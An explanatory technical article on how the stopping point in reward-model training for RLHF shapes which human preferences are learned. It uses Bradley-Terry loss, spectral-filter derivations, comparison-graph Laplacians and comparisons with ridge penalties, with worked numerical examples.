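# Early Stopping in Reward Model Training: What the Stopping Point Does to Learned Preferences

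## Reward models and what it means to stop training one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model so that its responses suit people better. Developers collect human comparisons between responses and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a single score, with higher scores for preferred responses. They then use the scores to train the *policy*, the language model that users interact with, or to choose among its outputs. Developers use comparisons in place of a written definition of a good answer because nobody knows how to write one.

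*Early stopping* means ending training before a network has completely fitted its data. Developers do it mainly to avoid overfitting, where a network keeps improving on the examples it has seen but gets worse on new ones. A reward model's data are people's judgments, so stopping early leaves some of those judgments less fully learned than they could have been.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on *preference pairs*, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a typical procedure. Contractors ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36 pairs. The annotators agreed with one another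 about 73% of the time, so a reward model that fitted every label would also have fitted a good deal of disagreement.

Turning pairs into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate, and most developers use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is a score that can take any value, gives

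P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The *margin* of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. It equals the log of the predicted odds that an annotator would make that choice, so a margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%. A reward model can therefore put two responses in the right order and still be wrong about how often people agree with that order. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted preference probabilities and the true frequencies.

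Training lowers the *Bradley-Terry loss*. For one pair with margin m, the loss is −log σ(m), which equals log(1 + e^(−m)), using natural logarithms. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the margin is 1 and the loss is log(1 + 0.37) = 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −1 and the loss is log(1 + 2.72) = 1.31.

| Margin | Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of extra margin |
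|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is one minus the predicted probability. A pair affects training strongly when the model ranks it wrongly, and only slightly when the model already ranks it correctly with confidence. The effect never falls to zero, because no finite margin brings the loss to zero.

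### Gradient descent and the linear case

To build the network, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the standard replacement in *WorldPM*, a study of large-scale preference training. It is a linear layer that maps the hidden state of the last token (the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the text) to one score. Developers then train the network by *gradient descent*. For each batch of pairs, the training program computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The *learning rate* sets the size of the move. One pass over the training data is an *epoch*, and a saved copy of the model at one moment of training is a *checkpoint*.

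The mathematics becomes tractable when only the last layer learns. Call the hidden state φ, treat it as a fixed list of features, and let the score be w·φ + b, a weighted sum plus a constant. The margin of a pair is then

m = (w·φ_chosen + b) − (w·φ_rejected + b) = w·z, where z = φ_chosen − φ_rejected.

The constant cancels, and so does every feature the two responses share, including anything that depends on the prompt alone. Training then minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−w·z)) over the pairs. This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Here the inputs are feature differences, there is no intercept, and the outcome is that the annotator made the choice recorded in the data.

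In an invented example, a linear reward model uses two features, length in hundreds of words and correctness (1 or 0). An annotator prefers a correct answer of 100 words to a wrong one of 300, so the feature difference is z = (−2, 1). If the current weights are (0.5, 1), the margin is −1 + 1 = 0. One step of gradient descent adds 0.5z times the learning rate to the weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become (0.4, 1.05) and the margin rises to 0.25. The weight on length moved twice as far as the weight on correctness because the responses differed by 2 in length and only 1 in correctness, although the annotator may have cared only about correctness. Each pair moves the weights along its own feature difference, and most of the theory of early stopping for linear models follows from that.

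For the linear case, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that when the true reward is also linear, the fully fitted estimate converges to it as data accumulate, although a policy trained on that estimate can still fail. In practice, training usually changes the features as well as the last layer. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, cautions that theorems about networks whose features barely move may explain convergence without explaining how features are learned, so results from the linear case need checking against real reward models.

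### How the scores reach the policy

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A *KL penalty* keeps the policy close to the model it started from. With this penalty, the algorithm maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives the exact solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is its score. A score margin of m between two responses therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by e^(m/β). With β at 0.5, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and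 a margin of 2 by 55.

*Best-of-N* sampling does not change the policy's weights. The policy produces N responses, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tested 113 reward models this way with 16 responses per prompt.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves its output unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the size of the scores also matters, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Some reinforcement learning algorithms remove part of this dependence. The one Wang and colleagues describe samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's spread. This cancels any uniform stretching of the scores, but not changes in the relative sizes of the margins between them.

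### Early stopping and training time

For a fixed dataset, loss, set of starting weights and update rule, training produces a sequence of models, one after each update. Early stopping means using the model from some step k at which further updates would still lower the training loss appreciably. This includes halting the run at step k or training past it and returning to that checkpoint. The *stopping criterion* is the rule that determines when training halts or which checkpoint to keep.

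The natural comparison for early stopping is the complete fit, which Zhu and colleagues define in *Iterative Data Smoothing* as the point where training fully minimises the loss. That point may lie at infinity. In the linear case, if some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss further, so any run that ends must stop before the complete fit.

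*Training time*, t, is the sum of the learning rates over all steps taken. It measures how far a run has gone better than a step count does, because steps differ in size. For a single pair with one feature difference equal to 1 and a weight that starts at 0, one step at learning rate 1 brings the margin to 0.50, and ten steps at learning rate 0.1 bring it to 0.45. Both runs have t = 1 and reach nearly the same margin, whereas five steps at 0.1 have t = 0.5 and reach only 0.24. As steps shrink, plain gradient descent approaches a smooth path through the space of weights, and t marks the position along it.

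*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives enough settings to estimate t for a real reward model. With 33,000 prompts in batches of 64, one epoch takes about 516 steps. The learning rate fell along a cosine curve from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to a tenth of that, averaging about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so t is roughly 0.0026 after one epoch. This value is nominal because the team used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so it is comparable only with values from similar runs.

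Training time also doesn't measure how often a run reuses its data. The InstructGPT team found that raising or lowering the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to performance, while additional epochs quickly overfitted the model. After the first epoch, each step trains the model on judgments that have already shaped its weights instead of on new ones.

### What early stopping is not

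A reward model can also fit its data badly because it is too small, or because its features omit something that annotators cared about. If no feature tracks correctness, for example, more training will not make the scores track it. Continuing the run distinguishes these limits from early stopping, because the training loss keeps falling if the model was stopped early and stays flat if it has reached the limit of its capacity.

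Learning-rate decay shrinks the steps as the run proceeds. It slows the growth of training time but doesn't set an end point, and developers commonly combine it with a fixed number of steps. But very fast decay can amount to early stopping. If the learning rate halves after every step, the rates never sum to more than twice the first one, so training time levels off near that value however many steps follow.

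Stopping the policy's training is a separate decision about a different network. It limits how far the policy is optimized for high scores, while the reward model's stopping point affects the scores themselves. Lambert explains that the corresponding failures also differ. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on. In *overoptimization*, the policy raises the reward model's score, but true quality falls because the score is an imperfect proxy for it. The length of the policy's run matters even with a KL penalty. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the exact solution to the penalized objective would multiply the odds of one response over another by e^50 if its reward were higher by 1, and a practical run is unlikely to approach that ratio.

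### Why one epoch is a decision

Some teams decide when to stop by monitoring the training run. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a reward model that developers retrain repeatedly as an agent gathers experience. The amount of data varies between rounds, so a preset number of steps made little sense. Training stops once the loss has changed by less than 10% from one step to the next three times in a row.

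Reward models for language models are more often trained for a single pass over the data, with no monitoring to decide when to stop. Lambert calls this the most common practice. It still counts as early stopping, because a second pass would fit the training pairs more closely. The one-epoch default comes from earlier runs in which validation loss (the loss on pairs kept out of training) got worse with more epochs, and later projects could adopt it without repeating the test. Malik and colleagues did repeat it and found that a second epoch sometimes helps.

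An epoch also doesn't fix how much training takes place. Halving InstructGPT's batch size would have doubled the number of steps within one epoch and, at the same learning rates, doubled the training time. One pass over the 15 million pairs in *WorldPM*, in batches of 10,000, takes about 1,500 steps. The arrangement of the data matters too. Shuffling all of InstructGPT's pairs into one dataset caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass, because each response could then take part in as many as K−1 separate updates. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting, also over a single epoch.

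The same project shows how much the decision to stop depends on what developers want to optimise. The developers stopped training the reward model when it began to overfit, but they kept training their supervised model, a language model that learns to imitate demonstrations written by people, despite the same warning sign. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the supervised model began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but that the team trained it for 16 epochs because longer training improved both its reward model scores and its human ratings.

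### The claim under test

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The claim to examine is that deciding when to stop training a reward model is an alignment choice, and that developers make it without recognising it as one. This claim rests on four premises.

1. **The stopping point changes which preferences the reward model learns.** Checkpoints from one run differ in how they rank responses or in the relative sizes of their margins, beyond any uniform stretching of the scores.
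2. **The change is not neutral between people or values.** What a shorter run leaves unlearned belongs more to some annotators than to others, or concerns some qualities of a response more than others.
3. **Common stopping criteria do not reveal the change.** A developer who follows validation loss, accuracy or an epoch count could pass over it without noticing.
4. **The policy inherits the change.** The difference survives reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling and appears in the responses that users receive.

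The claim depends on all four conditions. If checkpoints differed only by a uniform scaling of their scores, developers could undo the difference by adjusting β. If the unlearned part were spread evenly across people and values, stopping early would reduce accuracy somewhat without favouring anyone. If the shift were visible in validation loss, developers would already know about it when choosing a checkpoint. If policy training erased the shift, it would not affect users.

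## Early stopping as a spectral filter

For a linear reward model whose margins are still small, a short calculation gives the weights at any point in training. The result is a *spectral filter*, a function giving the fraction of the full fit learned so far along each independent direction. These fractions often differ a lot, so a run that stops early can have learned some preferences almost completely and others hardly at all.

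### Deriving the filter

When the margin m is near zero, the Bradley-Terry loss is close to a parabola:

log(1 + e^(−m)) ≈ (m − 2)²/8 + 0.19.

Minimising the parabola instead of the Bradley-Terry loss is a least-squares problem with a target margin of 2 for every pair. The approximation is accurate at first. At a margin of 1, the Bradley-Terry loss falls by 0.27 per unit of extra margin and the parabola by 0.25. At a margin of 2 the rates are 0.12 and 0, so training on the Bradley-Terry loss continues to widen margins that least squares would not. Disagreement among annotators keeps the approximation accurate for longer. If 73% of annotators prefer one response to another, and the data contain both choices in that proportion, the optimal margin is 0.92 under least squares and 0.99 under the Bradley-Terry loss.

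Putting m = w·z into the parabola and averaging over the pairs gives the path of the weights. As the steps shrink, gradient descent follows

dw/dt = ½ z̄ − ¼ M w,

where z̄ is the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses, and M is the average of zzᵀ, the second-moment matrix of the feature differences. The term ½ z̄ pushes the weights towards features that chosen responses have more of. The term ¼ M w holds them back, more firmly as they grow. The quarter is the curvature of the loss at a margin of zero.

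This equation couples all the weights, but a change of coordinates separates them. M is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are vectors that M stretches without turning. Each eigenvector is a *direction* in the space of features. Its eigenvalue s is the average squared difference between the two responses of a pair along that direction. If c is the component of the weights along one direction, and c* is its value in the full least-squares fit, then

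dc/dt = (s/4)(c* − c).

The gap between c and c* closes at a rate proportional to s, and no other direction affects it. From a start at c = 0, the solution is c = c*(1 − e^(−ts/4)). Absorbing the quarter into t, so that one unit of t now stands for four units of summed learning rate, leaves

fraction learned = 1 − e^(−ts).

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derive the same filter for ordinary regression.

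In practice, gradient descent takes steps of finite size. If the learning rate η also absorbs the quarter, each step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ηs, so the fraction learned after k steps is 1 − (1 − ηs)^k. For a direction with s = 1, ten steps at η = 0.1 give 0.65, compared with 0.63 from the continuous formula at t = 1. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) extends the result to any learning-rate schedule. The remaining gap is then the product of the factors 1 − ηs over all steps, each with its own η. When every ηs is small, this product is close to e^(−ts), where t is the training time.

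### Three directions at three stopping times

Suppose M has three directions, labeled length, tone and factual accuracy, with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The labels are illustrative, since each direction in a real model is a mixture of many features and may not match any quality people have a word for.

| Direction (illustrative label) | Eigenvalue s | Learned at t = 1 | Learned at t = 10 | Learned at t = 100 |
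|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tone | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

A direction with one-tenth the eigenvalue takes ten times as long to learn. At t = 10, the model has finished learning about length but has learned only a tenth of what it could learn about accuracy from the data.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the full fit puts a weight of 0.5 on each unit of length and 4 on each unit of accuracy, and one response is 1 unit shorter than its rival but 0.3 units more accurate. Under the full fit, its margin over the rival is −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7. At t = 10, the accuracy term has reached only 0.11, so the margin is −0.39 and the model scores the longer, less accurate response higher. By t = 100, the margin is positive again, at 0.26. In the linear case, then, the stopping point can change which response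 the model ranks higher, and adjusting β during policy training would not restore the full fit's ranking.

The eigenvalues do not depend on which responses annotators chose. Reversing the label on a pair turns z into −z, which leaves zzᵀ, and therefore M, unchanged. How fast the model learns along each direction depends only on which responses the developers paired and how the model represents them. The model could learn accuracy last because the two responses in most pairs were about equally accurate, or because the hidden state encodes accuracy faintly. Multiplying a feature that is uncorrelated with the others by 10 multiplies its eigenvalue by 100.

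Annotators' judgments affect learning through c*, the weight each direction would eventually reach. A weight's initial speed is s times c*, so a stronger preference makes it grow faster in absolute terms, but a small eigenvalue s can outweigh this. In the example, the accuracy weight will eventually be eight times the length weight, but it initially grows at about a twelfth of the speed. The model learns a preference early when the pairs differ strongly along it, whether or not annotators care much about it. Determining which qualities real reward models learn early requires measurement.

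### Why some finite time is usually best

Early stopping originated in applied mathematics. In an *ill-posed inverse problem*, such as recovering a sharp image from a blurred one, small errors in the measurements can produce large errors in the answer. *Landweber iteration* applies gradient descent on a least-squares loss to such problems, and mathematicians in the 1970s found that stopping it early kept the measurement errors from dominating the answer. In *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, Averyanov and Celisse (2020) trace the idea from there to the neural networks of the 1990s, when practitioners used rules of thumb to decide when to stop. They note that a theoretical understanding was missing until the 2000s.

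Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, connected these lines of work by showing that gradient descent on a random sample is a version of Landweber iteration and acts as a low-pass filter, letting through the directions with large eigenvalues and damping the rest. Their analysis compares two runs from the same starting point, one on the actual sample and an imaginary one on unlimited data. The imaginary run approaches the truth, and its remaining distance from it is the *bias*. The real run drifts away from the imaginary one as it fits the noise in its sample, and the gap between them is the *variance*.

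Yao and colleagues prove that, with a constant learning rate, the bias falls at least as fast as t^(−r) and the variance grows no faster than t/√n, where n is the number of examples. The exponent r is larger when the true function lies mostly along directions with large eigenvalues. Balancing the two bounds gives a stopping time proportional to n^(1/(2r+2)). If r is 1, sixteen times as much data justifies training for twice as long. The rule is hard to apply directly because nobody knows r for a set of human preferences.

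For least squares with a fixed set of inputs, Ali and colleagues give the expected squared error of the weights exactly:

error(t) = Σᵢ [ bᵢ² e^(−2tsᵢ) + (V/n)(1 − e^(−tsᵢ))² / sᵢ ].

In this sum, bᵢ is the true weight along direction i and V is the variance of the noise in each observation. The term with bᵢ² is the squared bias, which falls from bᵢ² to zero as training proceeds. The other term is the variance, which rises from zero to V/(nsᵢ). This final variance is largest where the eigenvalue is smallest, because a weight is hardest to estimate when responses barely differ along its direction.

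Near the end of a full fit, stepping back a little adds almost nothing to the squared bias, which depends on the square of a tiny gap, while the variance falls roughly in proportion to the step. So whenever the labels contain noise, the best time for a single direction is finite. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best t = (1/s) log(1 + nsb²/V).

Preference labels are choices between two options, so the formula applies to a reward model only approximately. When margins are small, each label is close to a coin toss between target margins of 2 and −2, which has a variance of 4. With 400 pairs, V/n is 0.01. If the true weight is 1 along all three directions of the example, the best stopping times are about 5 for length, 24 for tone and 69 for accuracy.

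A run has only one stopping time, so the choice is a compromise between directions. In this example, the total error of the weights is 1.01 at t = 10, falls to about 0.61 near t = 69, and rises to 1.11 at the full fit. But developers usually judge a reward model by its predictions, and an error along a direction affects the predicted margins only in proportion to s. Weighting each term by its eigenvalue gives a prediction error of 0.026 at t = 24 and 0.025 at t = 69, while the fraction learned about accuracy rises from 0.21 to 0.50. Two checkpoints can therefore predict almost equally well on average but differ considerably in what they have learned about a quality that seldom separates the responses.

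Sonthalia and colleagues prove that early stopping brings no benefit once the loss includes a large enough ridge penalty. This penalty is proportional to the squared size of the weights and damps the same weak directions as early stopping.

### Responses that annotators rarely compare

The matrix M has a simple meaning when a reward model has no features and keeps a separate score for every response, as chess ratings do for players. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this version as logistic regression in which the input for a comparison between i and j has 1 in position i, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

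Averaging zzᵀ over such inputs gives the *Laplacian* of the comparison graph, divided by the number of comparisons. The graph has a point for each response and a line for each comparison. Each diagonal entry of the Laplacian is the number of comparisons a response took part in, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of times annotators compared the two responses. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2019) shows that the curvature of the total loss is at most the Laplacian's largest eigenvalue times the same factor of a quarter as before.

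They also bound how long gradient descent needs to converge. The bound is proportional to d/a, where d is the largest number of comparisons for any one item and a is the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue. (The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to every score leaves their differences unchanged.) This second eigenvalue measures how well connected the graph is, and approaches zero as the graph comes close to splitting into separate parts.

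In a hypothetical example, ten responses are split into two groups of five, and annotators compare each pair within a group 19 times and each pair across the groups once. The Laplacian then has an eigenvalue of 100 for differences within a group and 10 for the difference between the two groups. By the time the model has learned 63% of the differences within the groups, it has learned 10% of the difference between them. If one group held refusals and the other attempted answers, a model stopped at that point would rank the responses sensibly within each group but score the two groups almost equally. This would happen even if annotators had favoured one group in nearly all of the 25 comparisons between the groups.

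The d/a ratio varies widely between comparison graphs. Fang and colleagues report a ratio of 3.4 for a simulated random graph of 1,000 items and 157 for professional tennis, where matches cluster by period. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) shows that when margins are larger, the average curvature between the true and estimated scores is still a graph Laplacian, but with a different weight on each comparison.

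Preference data for language models are an extreme case because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so no comparison links responses to different prompts. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, which means each response appears in about one comparison. If each response had its own separate score, these comparisons could not put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. Fang and colleagues point out that the missing links do no harm when one shared function of prompt and response produces every score, since what the function learns from one prompt applies to the others.

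When the reward model scores all responses with a shared function, a feature on which paired responses rarely differ corresponds to two groups that are rarely compared. If annotators seldom saw a refusal next to an attempted answer, the difference between refusing and answering has a small second moment, and the model learns that preference late. Developers choose which responses to pair, so their data collection partly determines the order in which the model learns preferences.

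### How far the theory reaches language models

The derivation above lets only the last layer learn. One way to extend it to the whole network is to assume that no weight moves far. The score of a response x is then roughly its starting value plus a weighted sum of the changes in the weights:

r(x) ≈ r₀(x) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀).

Here θ is the list of all the weights, θ₀ is its starting value, and g(x) is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight changes the score. The approximation is a linear model with g(x) as its features, so z becomes the difference between two gradients and the filter applies as before. The *neural tangent kernel* is the table of products g(x)·g(x′) for pairs of examples, and the approximation treats it as fixed throughout training.

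*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) tests how accurate the approximation is for RoBERTa base, a language model with 125 million weights. It compares the predictions of the model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights, with those of the linear version. It also varies a penalty that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. On a sentiment task, the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was 0.32 under the strongest penalty and 0.54 with no penalty. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, it was 0.11 and 0.21 respectively.

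The authors consider the agreement between theory and practice reasonable, but it seems looser than that in the sentiment figures. If 0.54 is an average per example in natural-log units, it is the divergence between a model that is certain of an answer and one that gives it a probability of 58%. The linear theory may still predict which directions such a network learns first, but it would predict the exact fractions poorly.

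The theory fits short runs best. Without the penalty, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' bound on the distance the weights travel grows in proportion to training time, so a model stopped early has had less time to leave the region where the linear approximation holds. Their proofs cover only squared loss and plain gradient descent, although their experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) includes an empirical check of the fixed-kernel assumption on LLaMA-3-8B, a much larger model. Neither study trained a reward model on preference pairs, so assuming the filter is accurate for reward models is an extrapolation.

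When the weights move far enough, the features change, and so does M. As the network learns to represent a quality that it first encoded only faintly, the eigenvalue for that quality can grow, which speeds up learning along that direction. The fixed filter doesn't capture this. Sonthalia and colleagues cite work on *grokking*, in which a model first overfits and generalizes poorly, then generalizes well after much longer training. One explanation is that the network moves from nearly linear training to learning new features. A developer who stopped such a run at the first sign of overfitting would miss the later improvement. Grokking shows that this can happen in some networks, but it is not evidence that reward models behave this way.

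The filter assumes plain gradient descent, but the InstructGPT team and many others train with Adam. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026), which studies networks that learn to map one function to another, treats Adam's adjustment of the gradient as a separate scaling factor for each weight. The network still learns direction by direction, but the directions and eigenvalues are those of the rescaled problem. Adam's momentum, which averages recent gradients, matters only for directions that are already learned quickly. At the usual setting, it changes the rate where the learning rate times the eigenvalue is around 0.1 or more. In the study's models that had stopped improving, this product was below 0.00013 for the directions with most of the remaining error. However, the analysis covers only a period in which the scaling factors barely change. It does not establish how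 Adam distributes the error earlier in training, the period that matters most for early stopping.

Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. At the first step, that estimate contains only the current gradient, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. If this continued, and each direction in the earlier example corresponded to a single weight, the length and accuracy weights would grow at the same speed. When the length weight reached its final value of 0.5, the accuracy weight would also be 0.5, an eighth of its final value of 4. Gradient descent, by comparison, has learned less than 5% of the accuracy weight by the time it has learned 99% of the length weight. With equal-sized steps, the order in which the weights are learned depends on how large each must become rather than on the eigenvalues.

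That calculation depends on directions lining up with individual weights, which they generally don't. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) has the same restriction, because it finds a clear interpretation of Adam's bias only when the curvature matrix is diagonal, meaning that the weights do not interact. Experiments still show that the optimizer changes what a network learns. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), gradient descent favoured simple features, while Adam learned richer ones and scored higher on test data, including under some shifts in the data.

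Zhao gives a reason to expect mixed results from adaptive methods. They can emphasise rare features, which helps when these are a stable signal and hurts when they are shortcuts that fail on new data. Adam might therefore speed up a reward model's learning of a rarely expressed preference, or of an accidental pattern in the dataset. No general formula can settle which will happen. *Watch Your Step* (2026) proves that, for some learning-rate schedules, no single penalty on the weights accounts for all the paths Adam can take. A model trained with Adam and stopped early can still have learned some preferences less fully than others, but the eigenvalues of M alone do not identify which ones.

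**The starting point.** The derivation began with all weights at zero, where an unlearned direction has no effect on the score. Fine-tuning begins from a trained language model. Sonthalia and colleagues give the general result, which for one direction is

c(t) = e^(−ts) c(0) + (1 − e^(−ts)) c*.

The stopped model mixes the starting weights with the fully fitted weights, in proportions that vary by direction. In *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, Jolakoski (2026) proves a similar result for training that repeatedly resets to a nonzero reference point. The average solution shrinks towards that point rather than zero, most strongly along the directions with small eigenvalues. The proof, like the formula above, applies to quadratic losses.

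A reward model that is stopped early keeps most of its starting weight on slowly learned qualities. Suppose the starting weights penalise accuracy, with c(0) = −1, while the full fit would reward it with a weight of 4. At t = 10 the weight is −0.90 + 0.38 = −0.52, so the model still gives accurate responses lower scores. If the starting weights were zero, stopping early would instead leave slowly learned qualities with little effect on the score. Nonzero starting weights may come from pretraining, a randomly initialised last layer or an earlier reward model, and the annotators had no part in choosing them.

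## Explicit penalties equivalent to stopping early

A developer can also limit how closely a reward model fits its data by adding a ridge penalty to the loss and training until the loss stops falling. In the least-squares approximation, early stopping learns a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the full fit along each direction. The ridge solution learns

fraction learned = s / (s + λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. (Relative to the average Bradley-Terry loss, the penalty adds λ/8 times the squared size of the weights.) The usual comparison sets λ = 1/t, which pairs a run stopped at t = 10 with a penalty of 0.1.

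| Direction (illustrative label) | Eigenvalue s | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | Early stopping, t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Tone | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Early stopping and ridge can both reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, the shorter but more accurate response scores higher than the other under the full fit, but 0.39 lower under early stopping and 0.35 lower under ridge.

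The methods differ more along the strong directions. Ridge still shrinks the length weight by 9%, while the stopped run has learned essentially all of it. A developer would have to stop training the length weight at t = 2.4, the tone weight at 6.9 and the accuracy weight at 9.5 to reproduce the ridge solution. Sonthalia and colleagues use separate stopping times like these to compare the methods, but caution that they are not a practical way to train.

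Jolakoski explains where λ = 1/t comes from. If the stopping time follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, the average of the stopped weights is exactly the ridge solution. With a mean stopping time of 10, about a tenth of the runs stop before t = 1, when they have not finished learning even about length. Each further unit of training adds less to the weights than the one before, so averaging over stopping times always gives smaller weights than stopping at the average time.

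### How much the errors can differ

Ali and colleagues prove that at λ = 1/t, the expected squared error of the stopped weights is never more than 1.69 times that of the ridge weights, for any t. The stopped run has learned at least as much as ridge along every direction, so its bias is no larger. It has learned at most 1.30 times as much, and this ratio peaks near ts = 1.8, where the fraction learned is 0.83 for the stopped run and 0.64 for ridge. Variance grows with the square of the fraction learned, so the stopped run's variance is at most 1.30², or 1.69, times that of ridge.

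This bound requires a linear true relationship, noise that is uncorrelated and equally large across observations, weights that start at zero, and very small steps. It holds for any features and true weights, and it also covers predictions on the training inputs. For predictions on new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove it only as an average over true weights drawn from a distribution that favours no direction. Under the same averaging, when each method uses its best setting, early stopping has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge.

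The gap is often much smaller than the bounds allow. In the earlier example with 400 pairs and a true weight of 1 along all three directions, the best ridge penalty (0.01) gives a total error of 0.601, and the best stopping time gives 0.610. Either way, the model has learned about half of the accuracy weight. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 features, Ali and colleagues found that the lowest errors of the two methods differed by 0.4%.

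### The exact penalty

Ridge at λ = 1/t only approximates early stopping, but Ali and colleagues also give the penalty that a stopped run minimises exactly. Its strength q varies by direction. Setting the two filters equal, s/(s + q) = 1 − e^(−ts), gives

q = s / (e^(ts) − 1).

The penalty q is close to 1/t along weak directions, where ts is small, and falls exponentially towards zero along strong ones. Sonthalia and colleagues extend the result to any learning-rate schedule, with q equal to s times the fraction still unlearned, divided by the fraction learned. If a large learning rate pushes a weight past its fully fitted value, the penalty along that direction is negative.

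A squared penalty can be read as a *prior*, a belief about the weights held before seeing any labels. The belief is that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, and a stronger penalty means a narrower distribution. Ali and colleagues show that its variance is V/(nq), where V is the noise variance and n is the number of observations. The next table gives the prior's standard deviation for 400 pairs, with V/n = 0.01 as before.

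| Direction | Penalty q at t = 10 | Standard deviation of the prior, early stopping | Standard deviation of the prior, ridge (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.00005 | 15 | 0.32 |
| Tone | 0.058 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.095 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Suppose the full fit gives accuracy a weight of 4. Under the prior equivalent to early stopping, that weight is 12 standard deviations from zero, while a length weight of 4 would be unremarkable. A developer who stops at t = 10 in effect assumes that annotators care little about qualities on which paired responses rarely differ, but assumes almost nothing about qualities on which the responses differ a lot.

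The prior equivalent to early stopping would be a strange belief to hold about people, because it depends on which responses the developers happened to pair. If they paired responses that differed more in accuracy, the prior on accuracy would widen, even though nobody had learned more about what annotators value. The ridge prior doesn't depend on the pairs, but it does depend on how the model scales its features.

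The prior also depends on the number of pairs. Along weak directions its variance is about Vt/n, so collecting 100 times as many pairs without training for longer would cut its standard deviation to a tenth. Training for one epoch roughly avoids this if the batch size and learning rates stay the same, because training time then grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

### Fine-tuning and weight decay

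When training starts from nonzero weights, the prior centres on those weights instead of zero. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, prove a version of this for linear models trained on a series of tasks. If the learning rate can vary by direction, stopping early on a new task is equivalent to adding a squared penalty on the distance from the weights learned on the previous task.

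*Weight decay*, the standard ridge penalty for neural networks, pulls the weights towards zero wherever they started. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), which adds a scoring layer to a language model, uses a different penalty that limits drift from the model's starting weights. Whether a penalty pulls towards zero or towards the starting weights can change the sign of a learned weight. In the earlier example where the accuracy weight started at −1, stopping at t = 10 left it at −0.52, whereas training to the end with a ridge penalty of 0.1 centred on zero gives 0.36.

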